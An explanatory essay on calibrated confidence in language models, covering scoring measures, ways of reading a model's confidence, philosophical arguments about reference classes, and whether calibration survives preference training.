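# Calibrated confidence in language models: what it should track, and whether it survives preference training

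## What calibration means and how it is measured

A forecaster is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If a weather service gives rain an 80 per cent chance on a hundred days, rain should fall on about eighty of them. Statisticians have checked forecasts this way for decades, and the same check works for language models. It requires a number for the model's confidence in each answer and a judgement of whether that answer was correct.

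Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time can differ in practical usefulness because of calibration. If one has low confidence on most of its errors and the other is as confident in its errors as in its correct answers, only users of the first know which answers to check.

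Research on calibrated confidence keeps returning to two questions. The first is whether confidence should track the single question at hand or a whole class of similar questions, and whether it should track the text a model produces or some state inside it. The second is whether a model can be calibrated after preference training without becoming less helpful. Preference training, which uses people's judgements of which answer is better, is one step in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated before any correction. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI (2023) described very good calibration in the pre-trained model and noticeably worse calibration in the finished one. Developers have published little about calibration since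 then. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Definitions and scores

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Calibration is defined over a population of questions, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. It also does not require much accuracy. A model that reports 0.7 confidence on every question and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence does not show which answers are wrong. Such a model lacks discrimination, which means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

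No finite test can check the condition at every value of p, so evaluators sort answers into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there. A reliability diagram plots that share against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point based on three answers can look as reliable as one based on three thousand.

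Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, accₖ is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and confₖ is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration by this measure.

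The choice of bins is arbitrary and can change the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew reliability diagrams for one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different. Papers also bin predictions differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. But when Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, swapped one ECE estimator for another, the measured difference between two kinds of confidence changed by only 0.005 to 0.027. Even so, small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

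The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a model that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The algebra takes one line. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model reports p, the expected penalty is

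q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only (p − q)² depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q. Under some other plausible scores, a forecaster does better by misreporting. If the penalty is the plain distance |p − y| instead of the squared distance, a forecaster with a 60 per cent chance of being right gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting 100 per cent.

Discrimination has its own measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting half:

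AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

where c⁺ is the confidence of the correct answer and c⁻ that of the incorrect one. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because only the order of the confidences matters, AUROC stays the same if every confidence rises by the same amount.

### A worked example with ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The answers stay fixed, and only the confidence attached to them varies.

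| Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 on five (four right), 0.4 on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 on five (four right), 0.85 on five (two right) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

If a model gives 0.9 confidence to each of ten answers and six are right, all the answers fall in one bin, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. Each right answer adds 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the total is 3.30 and the average per question is 0.33.

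Lowering the confidence on every answer to 0.6 brings ECE to zero but does not help identify the four wrong answers. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, warns against relying on ECE alone. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same degenerate case, in which ECE is zero and AUROC is 0.5.

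Splitting the questions into a 0.8 group and a 0.4 group keeps ECE at zero and adds information about which answers are more likely to be right. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Raising the two confidence levels to 0.95 and 0.85 leaves the ordering and AUROC unchanged but brings ECE back to 0.30.

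A decomposition that Dimitriadis and colleagues adopt shows where the Brier scores come from:

Brier = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score for always reporting the overall accuracy, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and it is the same in every row. Reporting 0.9 throughout adds 0.09 of miscalibration, the square of the 0.30 gap between confidence and accuracy. The 0.8 and 0.4 split has no miscalibration and subtracts 0.04 for discrimination. A reader therefore cannot tell from an improved Brier score alone which component changed. The uncertainty term can also mislead when two models differ in accuracy, because a model that is right 95 per cent of the time scores below 0.05 just by reporting 0.95 on everything.

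Binning can hide a much worse failure. If the confidences in the split are swapped, the group with four right answers gets 0.4 and the group with two right gets 0.8. The ECE is 0.40 when the groups are in separate bins, but it drops to zero when they share one wide bin, because average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.6.

The right measure depends on how the confidence scores will be used. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. That seems right for someone deciding whether a 10 per cent risk of error is acceptable. But a clinic that sends the least confident tenth of a model's answers to a doctor needs only the ranking of answers by confidence, which is what AUROC assesses.

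### Three ways to read a model's confidence

All of these scores require a confidence number, and there are several ways to get one from a language model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "What is the capital of France?" as an illustration. The figures below for this question are invented.

**Token probability.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To measure a model's confidence about the capital of France, an evaluator can list the options as (A) Rome, (B) Paris, (C) Berlin and read off the probabilities at the point where the letter should come. If B gets 0.72, A gets 0.05 and C gets 0.03, with the rest going to other text, dividing by the total for the three letters gives Paris a confidence of 0.90. Confidence is harder to measure without lettered options,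 because the model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and its probability is spread across these wordings. A common workaround is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long, but the result still depends on the phrasing as well as the fact.

To measure **sampling confidence**, the evaluator asks the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the generation, and groups the replies by meaning. The confidence in an answer is its share of the replies, so if eight of ten replies mean Paris, Paris gets 0.80. Nakkiran and colleagues have a strong language model reduce each reply to a short answer before they count. The method handles free text but requires many generations per question.

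**Stated confidence** is the confidence a model expresses in its written answer. For example, the prompt asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct, and the model writes "Paris, 0.95". Phrases such as "almost certainly" also count, once someone has established what probability readers take them to mean. This is the measure of confidence that ordinary users see.

So one model can have a confidence of 0.90, 0.80 or 0.95 in the same answer, depending on how confidence is measured. Measures also diverge in real tests. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, put the same multiple-choice questions to 23 model variants of up to 32 billion parameters in seven languages. Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by sampling confidence, verbal phrases and stated percentages. When stating percentages, the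 models favoured multiples of five and sometimes gave less than 25 per cent to an answer picked from four options, which is below the chance of a random guess being right. In a smaller check, the researchers gave mid-sized models the questions without the options. Token probability then had an ECE of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for verbal phrases. Both figures are poor, and the ranking from multiple-choice tests evidently does not carry over to free text.

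The same confidence measure can give different results depending on the prompt. In tests on five models and four question sets, Kim and Kang kept each answer, its correctness label and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The AUROC of token confidence rose from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. A change of scale alone cannot change AUROC, so the preceding text had also changed how the answers ranked. When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and had the model write only the probability, this stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it varied with how a correct answer was written. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore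 incomplete unless it specifies the confidence measure and the prompt.

### The stages of training

Language models are trained in stages, and training changes their confidence as well as their answers. Lambert (2026) describes the usual stages in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

A base model learns only to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Its loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule. The model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a base version of Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida.

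Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write examples of good replies, and the model trains on them with the same next-token loss.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. Judges, originally people and now often AI systems, see two replies to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a separate reward model to give each reply a score r such that

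P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model next generates replies of its own, and training pushes it towards replies with high scores. The quantity it maximises is the average reward minus β × KL. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, usually the fine-tuned model, and β sets the price of moving.

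Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. For each reply y, let m(y) be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference copy. DPO minimises

−log σ(β × [m(preferred) − m(rejected)]),

which raises the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. RLHF and DPO together make up what this literature calls preference training.

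Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judges with a program wherever the result can be checked automatically, for instance by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or by running tests on code. The reward depends only on whether the answer passes. Recent training recipes devote a growing share of their computing power to RLVR. They also combine several stages, so a drop in calibration between a base model and the finished product does not by itself show that preference training caused it.

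### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for miscalibrated probabilities leaves the model's weights alone. Temperature scaling divides the log-probabilities by a single number T and renormalises, which amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

If a model gives three options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, a temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At very high temperatures the probabilities become nearly equal, and as the temperature approaches zero the leading option's probability approaches 1. The order of the options never changes, so the model's top answer and its accuracy stay the same.

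Developers choose T by minimising the logarithmic loss on a held-out set of questions with known answers. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent by adjusting T alone. The held-out set must include some questions that the model gets wrong. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that if the model gets every question right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes overconfidence worse when the set was just too small to include any errors.

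Temperature scaling does little to improve discrimination. With two options, it preserves the ranking of confidences across questions, so AUROC does not change. With more options, the ranking can change somewhat. For example, at a temperature of 0.5, confidence on a question split evenly between two options stays at 0.50, while confidence on a question with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 rises from 0.40 to 0.57, so the second question now ranks higher.

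Users of language models know temperature mainly as a setting for how random generated text is. That setting uses the same formula as temperature scaling, but someone picks T by hand and applies it to every token. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a higher temperature always increases uncertainty for a single choice among fixed options, but they dispute the common belief that it always makes whole generated texts more diverse. A temperature that calibrates a model's confidence in lettered options is therefore not guaranteed to calibrate its confidence in free-text answers.

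## Arguments about the target: one question or the average over many

A person who asks a language model whether two medicines are safe to take together wants to know how much to trust that one answer. Calibration does not settle this, because it is a property of a set of answers. If a model gives 1,000 answers with 80 per cent confidence and 800 of them are right, the person still cannot tell whether theirs is one of the 800.

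The problem is clearest with a forecaster who knows only the average, like the model in the earlier example that gave 0.6 to all ten answers. In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, dynomight (2023) imagines two people predicting the tosses of a fair coin. One always says 50 per cent, and the other always says 0 or 100 per cent and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps predict a particular toss.

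Calibration also depends on how the questions are chosen. Any fallible agent would fail a test made up only of false claims in which it is more than 50 per cent confident, because its accuracy would be zero, however sensible its confidence is elsewhere. Real benchmarks can be skewed in the same direction, since their builders want hard questions. OpenAI collected the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual knowledge, adversarially against GPT-4's answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original SimpleQA study found that every tested model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy. Some of that excess, at least for GPT-4 and its close relatives, may come from how the questions were chosen.

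Calibration can vary by subject even when questions aren't chosen because the model got them wrong. In 2023 dynomight put 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold to GPT-4. Events that GPT-4 rated at 20 per cent happened 35 to 40 per cent of the time, and events it rated at 80 per cent happened 60 to 75 per cent of the time. But the model was well calibrated on sports and very badly calibrated on "personal" questions, such as whether the person asking would have taken a certain pledge by July. The results by category are noisy because the 5,000 questions were spread over 320 bins. Still, calling a model calibrated means little without specifying the set of questions, and those questions must be chosen without regard to whether the model's answers were right.

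### What a coherent forecaster expects of itself

Statisticians and philosophers argued about this in the early 1980s, mostly with weather forecasters as their example. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a forecaster who gives a probability for the next day's event, sees the outcome, and repeats this every day. The forecaster is coherent, which means that its probabilities obey the laws of probability. (If they did not, someone could combine bets that the forecaster considers fair into a package that is sure to lose.)

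Now let someone pick a test set of days. The decision to include a day may use anything known the day before, including the forecast, but not the outcome. Let πₖ be the average forecast over the days picked up to day k, and pₖ the share of those days on which the event happened. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must give probability 1 to the statement that

pₖ − πₖ → 0

as the number of picked days grows without limit. Picking the days with a forecast close to 30 per cent gives ordinary calibration at 30 per cent. Picking only days that follow a wet day gives calibration on those days, and so on for any other rule.

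The proof treats the forecaster's errors as winnings in a fair game. By the forecaster's own probabilities, outcome minus forecast has an expected value of zero each day, given everything known beforehand, so the errors average out over a long run. The choice of days must not depend on their outcomes. Otherwise, someone could pick only dry days and force pₖ to zero, as in the test built from errors.

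Dawid thought the theorem was a problem for coherence. Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each day's maximum temperature in Denver, and over many days 80 per cent of the temperatures exceed the median. Most people would start adding a few degrees to their forecasts. A coherent forecaster can't, because it already took the past record into account when it set each median, and a further correction would give one event two probabilities on the same information. So it has to attribute its bad record to chance, however long the record gets. Dawid proposed that forecasters hold their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical system and replace them when the record goes bad, even though this is incoherent. He doubted that any coherent set of probabilities could avoid the problem by correcting itself, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that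 none can.

In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence was never meant to guarantee good forecasts. For example, a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is coherent. He also pointed out that the theorem assumes a forecaster who has worked out in advance how to respond to every possible discovery, which no human can do.

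A language model is closer to the case that Dawid found harmless, a medical diagnosis program tuned on one set of patients and applied to others. Nobody treats such a program as infallible, so its makers can adjust it when its predictions conflict with reality. A developer who refits a temperature after seeing a bad reliability diagram does the same. The theorem does show why calibration has to be checked from outside, because a coherent forecaster assigns probability 1 to its own long-run calibration even if its forecasts are poor.

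Dawid's forecaster also learns each outcome before making the next forecast, but a language model taking a test usually doesn't. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed the case without this feedback. If the events are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their joint probability, a coherent forecaster without feedback expects to be calibrated only if it regards them as independent.

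The condition matters for test sets. Suppose a hundred questions all depend on whether a certain treaty dates from 1921 or 1922, and a model has 0.8 confidence in 1921. Its answers will be all right or all wrong, so the measured calibration error will be either 0.2 or 0.8, even though 0.8 may have been a reasonable confidence. A hundred questions on unrelated facts are much better evidence about calibration than a hundred drawn from the same few articles.

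### Frequencies and the reference class

If one dry day does not refute an 80 per cent forecast of rain, we must judge the forecast some other way. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, proposed judging it by frequencies. He evaluated an opinion by whether it was reasonable when formed and whether events later vindicated it. He argued that probability judgements are vindicated by being calibrated, as ordinary theories are vindicated by being true. On his account, an opinion is unreasonable if it rules out its own vindication in advance.

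Van Fraassen gives the example of a December day in Toronto. Someone looks up precipitation in an almanac, finds that it falls on about one day in five, and announces a probability of 1/5. The same person is then asked about snow, sees a cold, overcast sky, and announces 1/3. Snow is a kind of precipitation, so it cannot be more frequent than precipitation in any collection of days, and no run of events could vindicate both numbers. Van Fraassen proved the general result that a set of opinions can be vindicated if and only if it obeys the laws of probability.

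The problem in the Toronto example came from using two reference classes. A reference class is the group of cases whose frequency a probability is based on. One number was based on all days, and the other on cold, overcast December days. Van Fraassen gave no rule for choosing between them. He wrote that "Rationality is only bridled irrationality," meaning that it sets limits and leaves the rest to judgement.

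Van Fraassen did recognize that a large test can hide a bad judgement. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/6, and then gives 1/6 to rolling a one on each of a thousand rolls of a fair die. The 1,001 forecasts will probably be well calibrated overall, however bad the rain forecast was. That remains true even if the forecaster also gives 1/6 to *no* rain, which is absurd. Van Fraassen therefore allowed a judgement to be tested only alongside cases that the forecaster treats alike in every respect under discussion. In a benchmark, similarly, thousands of easy arithmetic questions could hide poorly calibrated confidence on a few dozen medical ones.

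Teddy Seidenfeld's *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) argues against calibration in both the long run and the short run. In the long run, with feedback, every coherent forecaster is almost sure of being calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. In the short run, a calibration score rewards hedging. Suppose a forecaster knows that ten of the next twenty days will be wet and has a fairly good idea which. Honest forecasts of 0.8 on ten days and 0.2 on the other ten will often show a small calibration error, because the number of wet days in the first group may be seven or nine instead of eight. A forecast of 0.5 on all twenty days has zero calibration error. The forecaster therefore scores best by ignoring what it knows about each day and forecasting the frequency across all twenty days, which is more predictable.

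The Brier score does not have this fault, because it is a proper scoring rule. The honest forecasts have an expected Brier score of about 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5.

*The calibration question* (1984) goes further and says that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of a single event. It treats calibration as a property of a person's opinions as a whole.

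The reference class problem underlies all of this. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates it with a life insurer who estimates the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year by counting deaths among similar past customers. No past customer matches Alice in every way, so the insurer has to choose which traits to match on, such as age, weight or medical history, and each choice gives a different probability.

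The same difficulty applies to a language model's answers. Suppose a model gives the year of a battle in medieval Georgia. To use invented figures, it might be right on 75 per cent of questions about battles, 40 per cent of questions about Georgia and 55 per cent of questions that ask for a year. If there are too few past questions about the years of Georgian battles, the data don't show which figure applies.

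Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the main interpretations of probability all face some version of the reference class problem. If so, treating a model's confidence as a credence, or degree of belief, instead of a frequency does not avoid the problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies the point to individual cases, where calling the number a credence leaves open which objective facts should constrain it.

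### Calibration on many groups at once

Computer scientists working on the fairness of algorithms have replied by asking for calibration on many reference classes together. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced this condition in 2018 as multicalibration. In the version that Roth and Tolbert use, let f(e) be the confidence for case e, and let F(e) be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For a language model, a case is a question with its answer, and the event is that the answer is correct. The confidences are consistent with a reference class S, to within a tolerance ε, if

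| E[f(e) | e in S] − E[F(e) | e in S] | ≤ ε,

so that average confidence in the class is within ε of the share of correct answers. They are multicalibrated on a collection of classes if this holds for every class in it. A class may refer to the confidence itself, as in "history questions answered with 0.8 confidence". With classes of that kind, the condition requires calibration within history and not just overall.

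A simple procedure achieves this by finding a class on which average confidence is off by some gap g, shifting every confidence in the class by g to close the gap, and repeating. Each shift lowers the average squared error within the class by g², so the overall Brier score falls by g² times the share of cases in the class. Because a Brier score cannot go below zero, the procedure has to stop.

Suppose half of a model's questions ask for dates and half for capitals, and it reports 0.7 confidence on all of them. If it gets 50 per cent of the dates and 90 per cent of the capitals right, it is perfectly calibrated overall. Reporting 0.5 on the dates and 0.9 on the capitals instead keeps it calibrated and lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. The model's answers are the same, but the lower confidence on dates gives a user a reason to check them.

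The guarantee holds with finite data. The amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so checking twice as many classes takes little more data. But it also grows as the rarest class gets rarer, so including a class that covers one question in ten thousand takes a lot of data.

Roth and Tolbert use the same idea to reconcile two models that both look good but disagree. If the models differ by more than ε on a sizeable share of cases, those cases can be split into two groups, one where the first model gives the lower number and one where it gives the higher. In each group the models' averages are more than ε apart, so at least one average must be off by more than ε/2. The larger group is big enough to test, and its data will reveal an error in at least one model and can be used to reduce it. After enough rounds, the two models nearly agree on nearly all cases. For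 models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert estimate that reaching agreement to within 0.05 on 95 per cent of cases takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points, leaving out constant factors.

That is a strong result about populations, but they are clear that it does not solve the problem for Alice. Two models can agree on 0.7 for her even though a third piece of information, which neither has, would change the estimate to 0.1.

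*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proposes a stricter requirement, that probabilities be right for each input, not just on average over inputs. Finite data cannot confirm this for an ordinary forecaster, because an exact case usually occurs only once, and a single outcome is compatible with any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem for numerical predictions by letting the forecaster randomise. Its 90 per cent interval can then cover the true value about 90 per cent of the time for almost any fixed input, because the randomness comes from the forecaster's own draw.

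A forecaster can meet such a guarantee without telling the user anything about the answer. It could ignore the question and choose at random, giving an interval that contains every number 90 per cent of the time and an empty interval otherwise. Its intervals would cover the truth exactly 90 per cent of the time on every question. Zhao and colleagues' training method also encourages informative forecasts, but that informativeness comes from the data, not from the guarantee.

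### Three targets for one settled question

Weather and mortality involve, or seem to involve, some chance, but many questions people ask language models have a settled answer, and the only uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance. The AI researcher Owain Evans gives the example of naming a composite integer between 1 and 100, a whole number that is the product of two smaller ones. There are 74 of them, so a model that picks at random is right about three-quarters of the time.

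Suppose the model picks 91. Its confidence might aim at any of these:

- **The correctness of this answer.** Since 91 is 7 × 13, the target is 1. Had the model picked 97, which is prime, the target would be 0.
- **The share of the model's own attempts that succeed.** For a random picker this is 0.74, whichever number it happened to write.
- **The success rate on similar questions.** This depends on what counts as similar. If the class also includes naming a prime (25 of the 100 integers) and naming a perfect square (10 of them), in equal numbers, the random picker's success rate is 36 per cent.

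Someone deciding whether to give the model the task at all should want the average, 0.74, but someone who already has the answer 91 wants to know how likely that answer is to be correct. If the model has no way to check its answer, 0.74 is still the best it can report. If it can check by dividing by 7, it should report something close to 1, because 0.74 would ignore the result of that check.

A model's repeated attempts at a question are a poor guide to how confident it should be when it keeps making the same mistake. A model that answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia has a sampling confidence of 1 and a success rate of 0, and further attempts will not produce a sensible intermediate confidence such as 0.6. That figure can only come from other questions on which the model is in a similar position and is right 60 per cent of the time. So when a question is settled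 and the model's answer is stable, its confidence has to be based on some reference class of other questions.

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state a confidence with each answer to arithmetic questions, using the model's average accuracy on each type of question as the label. The stated confidences were well calibrated, and they stayed moderately calibrated on types of question outside the training set. Such labels have a smaller version of the base-rate problem, since an easy sum and a hard one of the same type get the same label.

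### Before the answer and after it

Developers who train models to state their confidence have to choose a target explicitly. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model makes N attempts at each question and a program marks each attempt i as correct (cᵢ = 1) or wrong (cᵢ = 0). *CALIBER* sorts recent methods by what they then compare the stated confidence with. An instance-wise target is the mark on that attempt, cᵢ. A group-wise target is the average mark over all N attempts. A hybrid target is a weighted mix,

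λ cᵢ + (1 − λ) × (average mark),

with λ between 0 and 1. The methods also differ in when the model states its confidence.

| Method | When the model states confidence | Target |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | After answering | Instance-wise |
| COREA | After answering | Group-wise |
| DCPO | After answering | Hybrid |
| CoCA | Before answering | Group-wise |
| CALIBER | Before reasoning | Group-wise |
| CALIBER | After answering | Instance-wise |

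*CALIBER* argues that the target should depend on what information the model has. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so its confidence should estimate how often it will succeed. After reasoning, it also has a particular chain of reasoning and answer, so its confidence should estimate whether that answer is correct. The difference between the two estimates shows how much the reasoning changed the model's expressed confidence.

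Suppose a model tries the composite-integer task eight times and succeeds six times. The group-wise target is 0.75 for all eight attempts. The instance-wise target is 1 for the six successes and 0 for the two failures. With λ = 0.5, the hybrid target is 0.875 for the successes and 0.375 for the failures.

Using the group-wise target after the model answers is a more serious mismatch than using the instance-wise mark before it answers. If the model states its confidence p before answering, and its true success rate is s, the expected squared penalty against the instance-wise mark is (p − s)² + s(1 − s), by the same algebra as for the Brier score. The penalty is lowest at p = s, which is also the best report under the group-wise target. Using the instance-wise mark before the answer therefore adds noise to training without changing what the model should learn to report. Using the group-wise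 target after the answer does change it. A model that can tell 91 from 97 still does best by reporting 0.75 for both, so it stays calibrated, but its confidence no longer distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same question.

The hybrid target has a different defect, which is that it makes a model underconfident if the model can recognise its right answers. Such a model learns to give them a confidence of 0.875, although all of them are right. The argument for mixing in the group average must be that it makes training more stable, or that models are usually bad at judging their finished answers. In *CALIBER*'s comparisons, matching the target to the moment when the model states its confidence helped most on questions unlike the training set.

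Hu and colleagues draw a related distinction between confidence in a specific answer, which helps someone decide whether to accept it, and uncertainty over all possible answers, which helps a system decide whether to abstain or look something up.

### Questions on which people disagree

Some questions have no single right answer. If a survey asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and 60 per cent of residents say yes, there is no correct answer against which to judge a model's confidence of 0.95 in "yes". For such questions, Hu and colleagues propose instead that the distribution of a model's answers should match a reference distribution, such as the spread of opinion in a population.

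Hu and colleagues collect evidence that current models miss this target. Models answer survey questions about politics and morality with almost no variation from one sample to the next, as if everyone agreed. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes it better at predicting consensus views and worse at capturing disagreement. Hu and colleagues are arguing for a framework and do not claim that miscalibration causes all these failures.

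If 60 per cent of people would answer yes to a question, a model could say yes in 60 conversations out of a hundred, or it could state the percentage in every conversation. A model that can state the percentage may not be able to answer at that rate. Hu and colleagues describe models that, when told a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, repeat the figure correctly but do not produce heads at that rate. The stated percentage is more useful to someone who asks once, because a single sampled "yes" looks the same whether 60 or 99 per cent of people agree.

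The usual way of scoring answers can penalise a model that meets this target. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators call a comment rude, 40 per cent disagree, and the test's makers record "rude" as the correct answer. A model that reports 100 per cent for "rude" on every such comment gets a perfect calibration score. One that reports 60 per cent looks underconfident, although it has described the annotators accurately.

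The spread of opinion is the wrong target on settled questions. If a third of people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model should not say so a third of the time. Many questions fall between settled fact and taste. People who disagree over whether a remark was rude may differ in taste, or some of them may have misread it. The reference class problem arises again, because the spread depends on whether one counts the opinions of the city, the country or the model's users. Hu and colleagues accept that their measures are only as reliable as the choice of reference distribution.

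Much of the conflict goes away if the claim is stated in full. "A randomly chosen resident would say yes" is true or false for each resident chosen, and if 60% of residents would say yes, 0.6 is a calibrated confidence in it. Matching human opinion is then ordinary calibration on a different claim, one about what people would say, and a model can report that confidence alongside its confidence in any facts at issue.

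### Should confidence be about the single question?

The best argument for per-question confidence is that people act on one answer at a time. Someone who asks about taking two medicines together has to decide whether to call a pharmacist, and the model's average accuracy on other people's questions is relevant only to the extent that those questions resemble this one.

A sceptic can reply that nobody can check a single number, because a wrong answer given with 80 per cent confidence does not refute the 80 per cent. If a developer promised accurate confidence on every individual question, no finite test could show whether the promise had been kept. This is a good reason to reject the promise but a weaker reason to stop asking for the number, because tests on groups of questions can expose a method that produces bad numbers, even when they cannot show which ones are bad.

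The more serious argument against per-question confidence starts from the reference class problem. An answer to a settled question is either right or wrong, and any confidence between 0 and 1 comes from how often answers to some class of other questions are right. If nothing determines the correct class, per-question confidence is a group average that is less specific to the question than it looks.

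The number does depend on the class of questions chosen, but some classes are better than others. Splitting dates from capitals lowered the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17, and a split that carried no information would not have lowered it. Roth and Tolbert's procedure also shows that two models cannot keep disagreeing widely once there is enough data to test them where they differ. The sensible target is a confidence in the particular answer that uses all the information the model has, tested on groups of questions chosen in advance.

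The aim is hardest to meet on unusual questions, where the nearest reference class is small or empty. Users often need a warning most on these questions. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that models invent more false medical content about rare conditions, which appear less often in their training data. A test set will also contain few questions about those conditions.

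## Arguments about whose confidence is measured

A developer who has decided what confidence should be about still has to decide where in the model to measure it. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in a 2023 online comment on the calibration figure in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. The figure shows that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy much less well after post-training.

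Christiano gave the example of a model that is 80 per cent confident that the answer is A and 20 per cent confident that it is B. The person asking wants it to say "A" every time, or better still "probably A", rather than "B" in one conversation out of five. Preference training rewards the best reply, so the trained model should say "A" with probability close to 1, although its confidence that A is true may still be 0.8.

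With a suitable prompt, a base model's probability for each option is close to its confidence that the option is correct, or at least that the internet would give it as the answer. On Christiano's view, then, some of the apparent loss of calibration is a change in what this probability measures. He did not think the model was lying, since a helpful person would answer the same way.

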